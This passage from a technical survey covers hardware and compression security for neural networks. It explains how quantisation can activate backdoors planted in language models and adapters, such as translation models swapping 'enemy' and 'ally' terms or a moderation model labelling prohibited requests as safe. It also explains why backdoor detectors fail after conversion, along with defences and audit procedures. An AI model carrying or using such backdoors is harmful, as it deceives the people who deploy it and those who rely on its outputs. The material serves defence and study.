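The calculation can show which layers are sensitive, but it cannot show that a purchased network has no backdoor. Evans and Tanner estimated *L* numerically, so the threshold is not a strict guarantee. The threshold also applies only to the tested picture, and a manufacturer who doesn't know the trigger cannot calculate it for pictures that contain the trigger.

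### Language models and third-party adapters

Converting a language model to a lower-precision format can activate the planted behaviour without any trigger in the input. Dardini and colleagues showed this with two translation models, NLLB and M2M100, each with just over a billion weights. At 16-bit precision, neither model swapped terms such as "enemy" and "ally" when translating English military messages into Ukrainian. After conversion to NF4, a 4-bit format, they swapped 82.3% and 85.0% of these terms.

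The attack's success also depended on the converter. When the attack targeted an 8-bit format, NLLB swapped 84.0% of the terms in that format, 46.3% in NF4 and 5.1% in two other 4-bit formats. A manufacturer who tested one of those two formats and shipped NF4 would have badly underestimated the danger. The messages were synthetic and each experiment ran only once, so the exact rates are uncertain. The attack also lowered translation quality at 16 bits by 5 to 6 points on the 100-point BLEU scale, which a strict quality check might catch.

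Even with a trustworthy base model, a manufacturer can introduce a backdoor that quantisation activates by adding someone else's adapter, a small file of extra weights that tailors the model to a task. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments*, trained adapters that behaved correctly with a full-precision base model but misbehaved once its owner quantised it. One, for content moderation, began labelling prohibited requests as safe. The attacker did not alter the base model or the converter, and did not need to know the owner's settings.

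### Why detectors fail after conversion

Ordinary backdoors, which are active from the start, often survive quantisation. *TrojanMaxxing* (2026) tested vision-language models whose weights AI agents had edited to add backdoors. Quantising the models to 4 or 8 bits either left the backdoor working or made the model useless on clean inputs, so quantisation is not a reliable way to remove a backdoor.

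Detection is a separate problem. Pandey and Ye (2025), in *Quantization Blindspots*, put an ordinary white-square backdoor into ResNet-18 networks for CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs. They tried five defences:

- Neural Cleanse looks for a label that an unusually small patch can force on every picture.
- Activation Clustering looks for a separate group of pictures in the network's activations.
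- Spectral Signatures looks for pictures whose activations stand out along one direction.
- STRIP blends each picture with others and checks whether the network remains suspiciously certain of its label.
- Fine-Pruning looks for neurons that are inactive on clean pictures.

At 8 bits, all five defences failed on both datasets, while the backdoors still worked on 99.8% of CIFAR-10 pictures and 99.4% of traffic signs. But four of the five had also failed at full precision with standard settings. The benchmark therefore shows quantisation defeating only Neural Cleanse, which had found both backdoors in the full-precision networks.

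The patch sizes suggest why. On the full-precision CIFAR-10 network, Neural Cleanse needed a patch of size 215.6 for the attacker's label, compared with a median of 282.1 across the labels. At 8 bits, the size was 27.9 for every label. Pandey and Ye attribute this to flat regions and jumps that leave the search without useful gradients. Such gradient masking, already known to make some adversarial attacks fail, can also defeat a backdoor scan.

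At 4 bits, Neural Cleanse detected the traffic-sign backdoor but missed the CIFAR-10 one. Quantisation reduced the traffic-sign network's accuracy only from 96.0% to 95.6%, but it reduced the CIFAR-10 network's from 90.8% to 52.7%, so a manufacturer probably wouldn't ship the CIFAR-10 network. The 4-bit test rounded the weights but kept the calculations in floating point, which left gradients available. This may explain why Neural Cleanse could work at 4 bits after failing at 8 bits, so it may be worth scanning a floating-point copy of the rounded network.

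### Removing a dormant backdoor

Hong and colleagues removed their backdoor by fine-tuning the whole network on a small part of the training data, which cut its success rate to about 10 to 11% after conversion. Retraining only the last layer for a new task did not remove the backdoor, and 70% of pictures with the trigger received the same wrong label. Manufacturers often lack suitable data or the computing power to retrain a large model, so researchers have looked for repairs that need less data or computing power.

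QVec, which Yang, Tsai and Yu (2026) present in *Quantization as a Malicious Task*, uses task arithmetic. This technique treats the difference between two sets of weights as a direction that carries a behaviour. If *W* is the original network and *Q*(*W*) its quantised version, QVec moves the original away from the quantised version before converting it:

*W*′ = *W* − *α* × (*Q*(*W*) − *W*)

In the badge example, quantisation raised the weight from 0.298 to 0.301. With *α* = 0.3, QVec first lowers the weight by 0.3 × 0.003, to 0.2971. Quantisation then rounds this to 42 × 0.007 = 0.294, which is below the threshold of 0.3, so the neuron no longer reacts to the badge.

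With the scale unchanged and *α* = 0.3, the correction changes the stored value only for weights that rounding had moved by more than 0.385 of a step. If the rounding errors are evenly spread, that is about 23% of all weights. A supplier is likely to have pushed some important weights close to a rounding threshold, and the correction changes those. But it also rounds many harmless weights in the wrong direction, which can reduce accuracy.

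Yang and colleagues compared QVec with random noise and two earlier defences. EFRAP changes the rounding decisions, and LAC adjusts the quantised network's activations to match the original's. The results below are success rates for Hong and colleagues' backdoor attack, using ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet and MobileNetV2 on CIFAR-10.

| Defence | ResNet-18, 8 bits | ResNet-18, 4 bits | MobileNetV2, 8 bits | MobileNetV2, 4 bits |
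|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.7% | 99.0% | 96.7% | 97.9% |
| Random noise | 4.9% | 99.2% | 34.6% | 93.3% |
| EFRAP | 6.8% | 2.9% | 1.3% | 1.5% |
| LAC | 7.3% | 0.3% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| QVec | 1.5% | 1.3% | 5.2% | 11.1% |

QVec was the best of these methods on the 8-bit ResNet-18, though it lowered clean accuracy from 60.3% to 56.6%. The older methods did better on MobileNetV2. The noise results help explain why Ma and colleagues had recommended adding noise to the weights, while Hong and colleagues had found that it left the backdoor's success rate at around 99%. The effect of noise evidently depends on the attack, the network and the precision.

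QVec also needs a suitable *α*. Its search chooses the value with the lowest backdoor success rate among those that preserve enough accuracy. A defender who doesn't know the trigger or the planted behaviour cannot measure that rate. In *ReQOR*, Seo, Park and Park (2026) therefore tested QVec on language models with *α* fixed at 0.3. It suppressed most of the backdoors, but scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell by 4.9 to 11.4 points. QVec barely reduced the success rate of an attack that uses a few extreme weights to distort the rounding grid, from 68.2% to 65.6%. Yang and colleagues also exclude backdoors that are already active at full precision and conversion software that the attacker has altered.

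ReQOR repairs the quantised model's outputs. It runs 50 harmless prompts through the quantised model and compares each layer's output with what the full-precision layer would produce from the same input. It then finds the directions in which the two outputs differ most and adds a small correction that restores the full-precision result along them. With 32 directions per layer, average backdoor success stayed below 12% for every combination of model, attack and behaviour in the main tests. The success rate of the extreme-weight attack fell to 6.9%. Average memory use rose from 2.81 to 2.90 GiB, and MMLU scores improved slightly. The correction also adds arithmetic, so a designer should measure its energy use on the actual chip.

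Because ReQOR restores full-precision behaviour, it would also preserve a backdoor that was already active in the original model. Seo and colleagues did not test attackers who anticipate the defence and keep the differences small on harmless prompts.

### A procedure for checking a purchased model

The manufacturer should first record who trained the base model and each adapter. It should get the conversion software from its developer, not the model's supplier, because a tampered converter can plant a backdoor in a clean network. A digital signature shows that a file has not changed since someone signed it, but not that the signer was honest.

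The manufacturer should then do the conversion itself, using the product's exact settings, and keep the original model for comparison. If a supplier offers only a converted file, the manufacturer should ask for the full-precision weights too. Changing the converter, bit width or pruning ratio later produces a different network and requires another check.

Pandey and Ye advise running detectors before quantisation, which helps with ordinary backdoors but cannot reveal one that stays dormant until the model is quantised. The converted file therefore needs its own scan, preferably along with a scan of a floating-point copy of its rounded weights. To check that the scanner works on this type of network, the manufacturer can plant a test backdoor in a spare copy, convert it and scan it. Scanning a clean copy will show how often the scanner raises false alarms.

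The next step is to run the same inputs through the original and converted models and count those that only the converted model gets wrong. Li and colleagues propose a paired audit of this kind that counts errors separately for different groups of inputs and sets limits in advance. Suppose conversion introduces 100 errors in 10,000 pictures from the gate camera. Ordinary rounding is a plausible cause if the errors are spread across the labels, but if 80 change "person" to "nothing", the manufacturer should investigate before shipping the camera.

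Dardini and colleagues report that testing the exact quantised model would have exposed the planted behaviour in all their experiments, but those backdoors needed no trigger. If a backdoor responds only to a particular badge, even a million pictures without the badge may not reveal it. For behaviour without a trigger, the sample size limits how small an error rate the test can rule out. If 300 independent requests of one kind produce no new errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence.

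The comparison also misses any backdoor that is active in both versions, because their outputs match. Only the scan could find it, but a scan for small patches may miss a trigger that covers the whole picture. If the chip's software rounds the weights again when it loads the file, the manufacturer has to repeat the comparison using outputs from the device.

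## Choosing approximate multipliers

An approximate multiplier changes the circuit that multiplies a network's weights but, unlike quantisation and pruning, leaves the weights unchanged. No update can replace that circuit, so the designer has to measure its effect on security before manufacture.

### Simplifying an adder

A multiplier circuit works much like long multiplication. It multiplies one number by each bit of the other, shifts the results into the right columns and adds them up.

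Full adders do the adding. A full adder counts the ones among three bits in a column (A, B and a carry from the column to the right). It returns the count as a sum bit, which stays in the column, and a carry bit, which is worth twice as much and moves one column to the left. AMA5, an extreme simplification of the full adder, copies B to the sum and A to the carry and ignores the incoming carry, so it needs only two buffers.

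| A | B | Carry in | Exact total | AMA5 total | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | +1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | +1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The error always equals A minus the incoming carry, so AMA5 is wrong in four of the eight rows, by plus or minus one.

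An error of one in a column worth 64 changes the product by 64. The error also depends on how the adders are wired. For example, 3 × 3 should give 9. In binary this is 11 × 11, which puts one 1 in the ones column, two in the twos column and one in the fours column. In the twos column, AMA5 receives A = 1, B = 1 and no carry, and returns a sum of 1 and a carry of 1. If the 1 in the fours column is wired to the next adder's A input, that adder returns a sum of 0 and a carry of 1, and the product is 8 + 0 + 2 + 1 = 11. If it is wired to the B input, the adder returns a sum of 1 and a carry of 0, and the product is 4 + 2 + 1 = 7.

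### How the errors add up in a layer

A neuron adds hundreds of products, so the errors from an approximate multiplier accumulate. If the errors are independent, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the total error over *n* products has mean *n*μ and standard deviation σ√*n*. A 3 × 3 filter that reads 64 channels adds 576 products. Errors with a standard deviation of 10 and no bias typically add up to about 240, but a constant bias of 10 adds up to 5,760. Some recent designs therefore aim to make positive and negative errors cancel as the products are added. *Toward Energy-Efficient and Low-Power Arrhythmia Detection for Wearable Devices* (2026) lists four such designs, including one that cuts multiplier power by 45% with good accuracy.

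Some kinds of bias do little harm to accuracy. In *Defensive Approximation*, Guesmi, Baklouti and colleagues (2020) built a 32-bit floating-point multiplier from AMA5 adders. They simplified only the part that multiplies the significant digits, because errors in the exponent can ruin a network's accuracy. In 100 million random multiplications, the result was too large in magnitude 96% of the time, and the average error was 33% of the correct product. Yet the accuracy of LeNet-5, a small network that reads handwritten digits, fell only from 97.93% to 97.67%. If every product grew by the same third, the network's scores would all grow too, and the same digit would still score highest.

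Deeper networks tolerate less approximation. In the follow-up study, *Defending with Errors*, an approximate VGG-11 correctly labelled only 73% of a set of ImageNet pictures that the exact network had labelled correctly. Making the first convolutional layer exact raised this to 97%.

### What recent designs save

AMA5 is only one way to simplify a multiplier. The designs in *FAME* (2026) ignore the carries in some columns, which lets those columns work in parallel. DRUM multiplies only a few leading bits of each number. Logarithmic multipliers replace multiplication with addition. To multiply 5 by 6, they treat 5 as 4 × 1.25 and 6 as 4 × 1.5. They then add the fractions 0.25 and 0.5 instead of multiplying 1.25 by 1.5, and get 16 × 1.75 = 28 instead of 30.

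Kumar, Sankhe and colleagues (2026) compared eleven approximate designs in *SPARX*, using a ResNet-20 image network and CIFAR-10. These are five of the eleven, with the average error as a share of the largest possible product:

| Multiplier | Power saved | Average error | Network accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | – | 0 | 87.23% |
| ILM (logarithmic) | 81.5% | 1.04% | 84.41% |
| HRALM | 69.3% | 0.72% | 86.55% |
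| AS-ROBA | 68.8% | 1.27% | 86.70% |
| ROBA | 34.2% | 0.48% | 84.10% |
| DRUM | 24.1% | 2.02% | 85.77% |

ROBA had the lowest average error of the eleven designs, but it gave the network the third-lowest accuracy. DRUM's average error was four times as large, yet the network was more accurate with DRUM than with ROBA.

The saving for a whole device is much smaller. If the multipliers use 20% of its energy, ILM saves about 16% of the total and HRALM about 14%.

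The reported energy saving also depends on the baseline. In a simulated 45-nanometre process, the AMA5 multiplier used 51% less energy than an exact 32-bit multiplier. An exact multiplier for bfloat16, a 16-bit floating-point format, used 60% less than the 32-bit one, with no loss of accuracy. *Defending with Errors* reports an 81% saving for an approximate bfloat16 multiplier over the exact 32-bit one, but the saving is about 52% compared with the exact bfloat16 version.

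### The claim that inexact multipliers protect

Guesmi and colleagues proposed that the same errors could defend a network without retraining or extra energy. They used approximate multipliers in the convolutional layers of LeNet-5 and of AlexNet, a larger network trained on CIFAR-10. They considered three attackers. The first knew the exact network but not that the device used approximate arithmetic, the second could only query the device and train a copy on its outputs, and the third knew everything.

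The attacker who knew only the exact network prepared adversarial examples that fooled it every time, then tried them on the approximate one. The table gives the success rates of five of the eight attacks. C&W, DeepFool and HopSkipJump search for the smallest change that fools the network. HEAP is another approximate multiplier, with an average error of 12% of the correct product instead of 33%.

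| Attack | LeNet-5, AMA5 | LeNet-5, HEAP | AlexNet, AMA5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 12% | 16% | 38% |
| PGD | 28% | 30% | 31% |
| C&W | 1% | 6% | 17% |
| DeepFool | 17% | 18% | 35% |
| HopSkipJump | 2% | 4% | 12% |

Across all eight attacks, the average success rate with AMA5 was 13% on LeNet-5 and 30% on AlexNet. Attacks that used a trained copy succeeded at most 27% of the time on the approximate LeNet-5.

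White-box tests were much harder to run because simulating the circuit took five to six days per adversarial example. Guesmi and colleagues therefore tried only C&W and DeepFool, on a small number of digits. Both attacks still worked but needed larger changes than on the exact network. Their average ℓ2 size rose by 1.23 for C&W and 5.12 for DeepFool.

The proposed explanation is that the approximate multiplier makes the network more confident. Its errors are largest when the inputs are large, which happens when part of a picture closely matches a filter, so strong matches become stronger and the winning label gains a bigger lead. In a sample of 1,000 digits, the lead was above 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1 for 74.5% of digits in the approximate network, compared with fewer than 20% in the exact one. An attacker should then need to change the picture more to overturn the label.

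The HEAP results don't fit this explanation well. HEAP enlarged only 34% of products and weakened the features that AMA5 strengthened, yet it also blocked most of the transferred examples. A simpler explanation is that the smallest successful change leaves an image barely past the exact network's decision boundary, so almost any disturbance to the arithmetic can push it back. Exact bfloat16 arithmetic, whose errors are far smaller, stopped none of the transferred examples in *Defending with Errors*.

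### Testing more multipliers

In *Is Approximation Universally Defensive Against Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks?*, Siddique and Hoque (2021) asked whether the benefit was general. They tried eight approximate multipliers in LeNet-5 and seven in AlexNet, all from EvoApprox8b, a library of 8-bit circuits designed by a genetic algorithm. They prepared ten attacks on the exact networks and tested each at fixed strengths from very weak to very strong.

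Contrast reduction, which moves every pixel towards mid-grey, produced the most striking result. At an ℓ2 limit of 1.5, the exact LeNet-5 lost 0.06% accuracy, while an approximate version using the JV3 multiplier fell from 93% to 45%, a loss of 48 points. The other seven approximate networks stayed at 87% or above. The paper gives the loss as 53% because it measures from the exact network's 98% accuracy, and its text attributes the loss to a different multiplier, although its table shows it in JV3.

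An attacker can reduce contrast without knowing anything about the network, and fog or poor light could have a similar effect on a gate camera. At this limit, the attack brightens a black background by about 14 of 255 levels. Most of a digit picture is black, and many approximate multipliers give exact results when an input is zero. Once the background is no longer zero, hundreds of pixels may contribute errors, which could explain why such a faint change did so much damage.

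JV3 also did badly against PGD. At an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05, the network using it lost 23 points of accuracy, while the exact network lost 1. But a multiplier's effect on accuracy depended on the attack. In a preliminary test, another multiplier made LeNet-5 more accurate than the exact version under PGD but much less accurate under contrast reduction.

The approximate AlexNets, by contrast, performed much like the exact one under nearly every attack. This may be due more to the choice of multipliers than to the network or the images. Siddique and Hoque selected a separate set of multipliers for each network, and the AlexNet set lowered clean accuracy by at most 2 points, compared with up to 8 for the LeNet-5 set.

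### Why the two studies disagree

Both studies used LeNet-5 and AlexNet on the same two datasets, so the networks alone cannot explain the conflict. The multipliers, however, differed greatly. An average error of 33% of the correct product is far larger than the error of most circuits in the library, and the least error-prone of those circuits behaved almost the same as an exact multiplier under attack.

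The attacks also differed. Several of Guesmi and colleagues' attacks stopped at the smallest change that fooled the network, and a small disturbance can undo such a change. Siddique and Hoque used fixed limits on the size of the change, and an attack with a generous limit can push a picture well past the decision boundary. They prepared every adversarial example on an exact network, so their results provide little evidence about an attacker who targets the approximate network directly.

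*Exploring DNN Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks Using Approximate Multipliers* (Askarizadeh, Farahmand and colleagues, 2024) added two larger networks. Lookup tables cut the time for one simulated evaluation of ResNet-50 to 88 seconds. A version of DRUM that keeps only 3 of 8 bits lowered ResNet-50's robust accuracy by up to 30 points. Another design, scaleTRIM, raised or lowered it by 8 to 10 points, depending on the settings and the attack.

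The gains may be partly due to chance. On LeNet-5, the best improvement was 1.5625 percentage points, which is exactly one image in 64, so the test set probably contained only 64 images. The larger networks were also tested on a subset of the images, and each result is the best or worst of many combinations of multiplier, attack and limit. A designer should not choose a multiplier because of a 10-point gain found this way.

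### Did the white-box tests exclude gradient masking?

Several results suggest that gradient masking was present. *Defending with Errors* reports that stacking approximate layers made many input gradients vanish. On CIFAR-10, at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.06, its approximate network kept 80% accuracy under FGSM and 90% under PGD. PGD takes 40 steps and FGSM takes one, so PGD should have done more damage.

The extra confidence could be part of the cause, as it was in the binary networks that Gupta and Ajanthan attacked. Suppose an exact network gives two labels scores that differ by 1.5. If two approximate layers each enlarge the scores by a third, the difference grows to 2.67. The gradient depends on the gap between the higher-scoring label's probability and 1, which shrinks from 0.18 to 0.07 even though the picture is no further from the decision boundary.

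The earlier white-box test has a related weakness, because an attack's smallest successful change can overstate the distance to the boundary. If the boundary had moved 5.12 further away, as the DeepFool figure implies, C&W could not have succeeded with an average increase of 1.23. The approximate network's uneven gradients probably hindered DeepFool and may have hindered C&W too.

*Defending with Errors* acknowledges that an adaptive attack should be possible, because the multiplier makes the same error each time it receives the same inputs. An attacker could use the gradient of an exact multiplier as a substitute. The published white-box tests do not include this attack, so they are weak evidence of robustness.

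### The case against a fixed error

Samavatian and colleagues, who showed that such defences fail easily against high-confidence adversarial examples, also tried using approximation to detect attacks. They ran each image through an exact and an approximate network and treated any disagreement as a sign of attack. This worked well on weak adversarial examples but caught fewer than half of the most confident ones.

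Larger errors did not solve the problem. In a separate test that injected errors directly into the activations, error rates below 50% caught few attacks, while a rate of 100% caught most but also flagged 80% of harmless pictures. A fixed error is either too small to catch adversarial examples that the network classifies confidently or so large that it also flags ordinary pictures on which the network is unsure.

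DNNShield, their alternative, randomly drops weights and compares the result with an exact run. It drops more weights when the network is more confident, and an attacker cannot predict which ones. In their tests, it detected 86% of adversarial examples on VGG16 and 88% on ResNet50, and it remained effective against attackers who knew about the defence. But it needs several passes for each picture and takes 1.53 to 2 times as long as an unprotected network. With the prototype's power overhead of up to 5%, that means roughly 60 to 110% more energy per picture, which would cancel most savings from approximate arithmetic.

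### Faults in an approximate circuit

*Exploring Fault-Energy Trade-offs in Approximate DNN Hardware Accelerators* (Siddique, Basu and Hoque, 2021) simulates stuck output bits in one exact and ten approximate multipliers, used in networks that recognise handwritten digits or pictures of clothing. In the best-known comparison, a bit stuck at 1 caused a 66% accuracy loss in a clothing-recognition network with approximate multipliers, but only a 9% loss in the exact version.

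Both figures use the fault-free exact network as the starting point, so the 66% includes whatever accuracy the approximate multiplier had already lost. The digit results make it possible to separate the two effects. In this table, the tenth bit of the product, worth 512, is stuck at 0 in the first layer:

| Multiplier | No fault | With fault | Loss from the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 94.8% | 86.5% | 8.3 points |
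| KX2 | 94.5% | 85.7% | 8.8 points |
| KTY | 68.2% | 16.3% | 51.9 points |

KTY made the network much more sensitive to the fault, but the network also misread a third of digits without the fault, so few manufacturers would ship it. KX2 barely changed clean accuracy or fault tolerance. The fault study is therefore a good reason to avoid aggressive multipliers, but not all approximate ones.

Faults in the first layer usually did more harm than faults near the output, because their effects passed through the rest of the network. With one multiplier, a bit stuck at 1 lowered accuracy by 56 points in the first layer and 3 in the last. In a real array, the same multiplier may serve every layer, so a separate exact circuit for the first layer would help only that layer.

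Approximation can also reduce the overhead of redundant circuits that protect against faults, as in work described in *Special Sessions* (Sahoo, Deveautour and colleagues, 2025). Three exact multipliers that vote on each product use about three times the power of one. An exact multiplier with two approximate copies, each using 81.5% less power, would use only about 1.4 times as much. Because the copies would not match the exact multiplier bit for bit, comparing their outputs could catch only faults that cause errors larger than the normal approximation error.

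### What approximate circuits leak

Approximate arithmetic makes power measurements noisier. In *Security of Approximate Neural Networks against Power Side-channel Attacks*, Japa, Miskelly and colleagues (2025) measured how many power traces an attacker needed to recover a weight. The attacker needed 48 traces for an exact circuit, at least 200 for an approximate one, and more than 1,024 for some forms of approximation. Lowering the voltage gave the best balance of security, power and speed, and overclocking also did much better than simplifying the circuit.

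This improvement is small if an attacker can keep the device. A camera that processes 100 pictures a second would produce 200 traces in two seconds and 1,024 in about ten.

Deliberate randomness does not always improve security. *Double Strike* (Casalino, Méndez Real and colleagues, 2026) examined a defence that randomly skips unimportant multiplications to confuse power measurements. The power traces revealed which multiplications were important, and the researchers recovered 96% of the important weights they targeted. An attacker might also learn to subtract the noise in *SPARX*, because its generator has only 4 bits of state and so repeats after at most 15 values.

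### Choosing by more than average error

The average error in a circuit's data sheet usually assumes that all inputs are equally likely. In a neural network they are not, and a better estimate weights each error by how often the network uses that pair of inputs:

μ = Σ *p*(*a*, *w*) × (approximate product − *a* × *w*)

Here *p*(*a*, *w*) is the share of multiplications that combine activation *a* with weight *w*. The same shares also give the standard deviation, which can be used to calculate the likely error in a whole layer.

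Suppose one multiplier is exact for zero and too high by 100 for everything else, while another is always too high by 40. With evenly spread inputs, the second has a much lower average error. If 70% of the activations are zero, the first is better, because its average error falls to 30. But a foggy picture that produces few zero activations would push that average back towards 100, so the designer should repeat the calculation for pictures with low contrast, noise and poor light.

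Combined scores can hide such differences. Kumar and colleagues chose ILM using two scores that multiply or divide measures of speed, power, area and arithmetic error. Neither includes the network's accuracy, with or without an attack. In the earlier example, where multipliers use 20% of the device's energy, ILM saves only about 2.4 percentage points more of that energy than HRALM and loses 2.1 points of accuracy. HRALM may well be the better choice for a gate camera, though ILM is about half the size and more than twice as fast.

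The designer should then test each shortlisted multiplier with a white-box attack that uses the multiplier's own product table in the forward pass, and with high-confidence adversarial examples from the exact network. The results should be compared with those for an exact multiplier of the same bit width, so that the effects of quantisation are not attributed to the approximation. To test for faults, the designer should force each output bit to 0 and then to 1, and measure the loss from that multiplier's own fault-free accuracy. If the network needs retraining to work with the multiplier, all these tests must be run after retraining. Armeniakos, Zervakis and colleagues (2022) point out in *Hardware Approximate Techniques for Deep Neural Network Accelerators* that retraining may be impossible when the model or its data belong to someone else.

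The option to switch back to exact arithmetic is also worth the extra circuitry it needs. *A Reconfigurable Multiplier Architecture for Error-Resilient Applications in RISC-V Core* (2026) notes that most approximate designs fix their accuracy at design time. In *SPARX*, however, one bit in an instruction switches between exact and approximate multiplication. If someone publishes an attack on the approximate mode of such a chip, the manufacturer can turn that mode off with an update, although this shortens battery life.

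## Lowering the memory voltage

Memory run at too low a voltage returns errors that differ from chip to chip, whereas an approximate multiplier gives the same wrong products on every chip of a design. Software can often change the memory voltage, and with it the number of errors. The designer therefore needs a network that tolerates errors in unknown places and a voltage control that an attacker cannot reach.

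### Why energy falls and errors rise

To switch a wire or a memory cell to 1, a circuit charges its capacitance *C* to the supply voltage *V*. The charge is *C* × *V*, and the supply delivers it at voltage *V*, so the energy is *C* × *V*². Omidi, Tahmasivand and colleagues (2026), in *Faults That Fortify*, give the power of a whole chip as

*P* = *α* × *C* × *V*² × *f* + *I* × *V*

where *α* is the share of the circuit that switches in each clock cycle, *f* is the clock frequency and *I* is the current that leaks through the transistors. A lower voltage reduces both terms. A slower clock reduces the first term too, but each calculation then takes longer, so it needs just as much switching energy as before.

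An SRAM cell stores its bit in a pair of inverters that hold each other's state, and two more transistors connect the pair to the wires for reading and writing. *Energy Efficient Near-Threshold Voltage Massive MIMO Computing* (2026), a study of radio hardware, simulated such cells with small manufacturing differences between their six transistors. As the voltage drops, the transistors drive less current and the cell has less margin against disturbance. The cells with the most mismatched transistors fail first. Small mismatches are much more common than large ones, so each further step down in voltage causes many more cells to fail than the last.

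*Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness* (Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues, 2021) starts from measurements of 14-nanometre SRAM. As the voltage drops below *V*min, the lowest voltage without errors, the share of wrong bits rises exponentially. At an error rate of 1%, each memory access uses about 30% less energy than at *V*min. Because energy scales with the square of voltage, this corresponds to a voltage cut of about 16%.

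Larger savings in the literature are often measured against a higher starting voltage. *Implementing Binary Transformers with Approximate Memories with Permutation Invariance Enabled Selective (PIES)* (2026) cites a 28-nanometre SRAM that saved 71.6% of its dynamic power at the same 1% error rate. Under the square law, the voltage would have to fall by almost half to save that much, so the comparison is probably with the normal operating voltage, which includes a safety margin above *V*min. A manufacturer could get part of the saving without errors by reducing that margin. The paper also cites a 56% cut in energy per access at 76% of *V*min, where more than 10% of bits can be wrong. However, 56% is more likely the energy that remains, since 0.76² is 0.58.

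### Where the errors appear

A memory cell that fails at one voltage usually fails at every lower voltage too. Raising the voltage therefore removes errors from a chip's error pattern but rarely causes new cells to fail.

Stutz and colleagues show that two chips can have very different error patterns. Errors were scattered almost at random on one chip, while on the other they ran along columns of the memory and most turned a 0 into a 1. A faulty column can corrupt the highest bit of many weights at once.

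### What an error-correcting code can repair

The usual code for memory, called SECDED, adds 8 check bits to every 64-bit word, or 12.5% more storage. It repairs one flipped bit per word and detects two. If each bit flips independently with a probability of 1%, a 64-bit word has

- no errors with probability 0.99⁶⁴ = 52.6%
- one error with probability 64 × 0.01 × 0.99⁶³ = 34.0%
- two or more errors with probability 13.5%

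A network of one million 8-bit weights takes up 8 million bits, or 125,000 words of 64 bits each. About 80,000 of those bits would be wrong, and about 16,800 words would have more errors than the code can repair. If the check bits are stored in the same low-voltage memory, each word has 72 bits that can fail, and about 20,300 words would be unrepairable.

At an error rate of 0.01%, only two or three words in the whole network would have more than one error, so the code works for a small cut in voltage. Servers use stronger codes, but *From Arithmetic to Logic* (2026) points out that edge accelerators often lack the energy and silicon for them.

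### The highest bit and the lowest

The earlier 8-bit example stored a weight of 0.3 as the integer 43, or 00101011 in binary. Flipping the lowest bit changes the weight to 0.294. Flipping the highest bit, which counts for −128, changes it to −0.595, a shift 128 times as large.

This can be worked out for a whole layer. Let *R* be the width of the range that the integers cover. Flipping the highest bit moves a weight by *R*/2, flipping the next one moves it by *R*/4, and so on. If each bit flips with a small probability *p*, the expected squared error per weight is roughly

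*p* × *R*² × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) ≈ *p* × *R*²/3

The highest bit accounts for three quarters of the total. A wide range makes the weights more fragile, but using fewer bits does not in itself, because the total is almost the same for 4 bits as for 8. Floating-point weights are far more fragile, because one flipped exponent bit can turn 0.3 into about 10³⁸. *From Arithmetic to Logic* cites a finding that lower precision improves fault tolerance, and the fragility of floating-point weights probably explains much of it.

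Bit errors also distort the weights much more than rounding does. In the 8-bit network that Stutz and colleagues studied, the weights had over 2,000 times the power of the rounding errors. At a bit error rate of 1%, the bit errors had slightly more power than the weights.

### Choosing a robust number format

Stutz and colleagues made a network tolerant of random errors in three steps, using a CIFAR-10 network with 5.5 million weights. They averaged its accuracy over 50 random error patterns. The first step changes only how the 8-bit integers represent the weights. Each row below adds one change to the row above:

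| Number format | No errors | 0.05% of bits wrong | 0.5% of bits wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One range for the whole network | 95.4% | 14.0% | 9.3% |
| A separate range for each layer | 95.6% | 94.5% | 75.2% |
| Range from smallest to largest weight | 95.6% | 93.5% | 59.2% |
| Unsigned integers | 95.6% | 93.0% | 83.0% |
| Rounding to the nearest integer | 95.7% | 94.9% | 88.7% |

Giving each layer its own range helps because a layer of small weights no longer has to use the wide range of a layer with large ones. Fitting the range to the smallest and largest weights narrows it further, but this reduced accuracy until the team also switched to unsigned integers. They attribute the drop to the sign bit, which no longer matches the sign of the weight when the range is not centred on zero.

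In the last row, proper rounding replaces a common shortcut in which software simply drops the fraction. Training can compensate for the shortcut as long as the memory works, so it barely affects clean accuracy, and a designer who tests only at normal voltage would probably never notice it. At 4 bits, with weight clipping and an error rate of 0.5%, accuracy was 9.6% with the shortcut and 92.3% with proper rounding.

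### Spreading the work over more weights

The second step, weight clipping, keeps every weight within a fixed limit during training. The smaller range does not by itself make the network more robust, because halving all the weights would also halve the errors, which would be just as likely to change the network's decisions.

Clipping works because training also rewards confident answers, which need large differences between the final scores. If no weight can be large, the network has to combine many weights to produce those differences. Suppose a neuron must output 1 and all its inputs are 1. It could use one weight of 1 or ten weights of 0.1, and in each case the largest weight sets the range of values that can be stored. Flipping the highest bit of the single weight reduces the output to about 0, while flipping the highest bit of one of the ten changes it by only about 0.1. A flip is ten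 times as likely with ten weights, but the expected squared error is still a tenth as large, because 10 × 0.1² = 0.1.

Stutz and colleagues tested this explanation by training a clipped network to reach 90% confidence instead of 100%. This target requires smaller scores, so the network should have relied on fewer weights and tolerated bit errors less well. Consistent with this, its accuracy at a 1% bit error rate fell from 86.9% to 70.6%.

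A limit of 0.05 raised accuracy at that error rate from 68.0% to 92.8% but lowered clean accuracy by 1.1 points. Setting a separate limit for each layer gave higher accuracy on both measures. Accuracy also depends on the type of normalisation, which rescales the activations between layers. At a 1% error rate, a clipped network had 81.7% accuracy with batch normalisation, a very common type, and 91.1% with group normalisation.

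Clipping may conflict with pruning because it leaves fewer weights at zero and relies on the redundancy that pruning removes. A designer who wants to use both needs to test them together.

### Training with random errors

The third step, random bit error training, flips bits during training. In each step, the program

1. quantises the weights and calculates the loss as usual
2. flips each bit of a copy with probability *p* and calculates the loss again
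3. uses the gradients from both calculations to update the original, unrounded weights.

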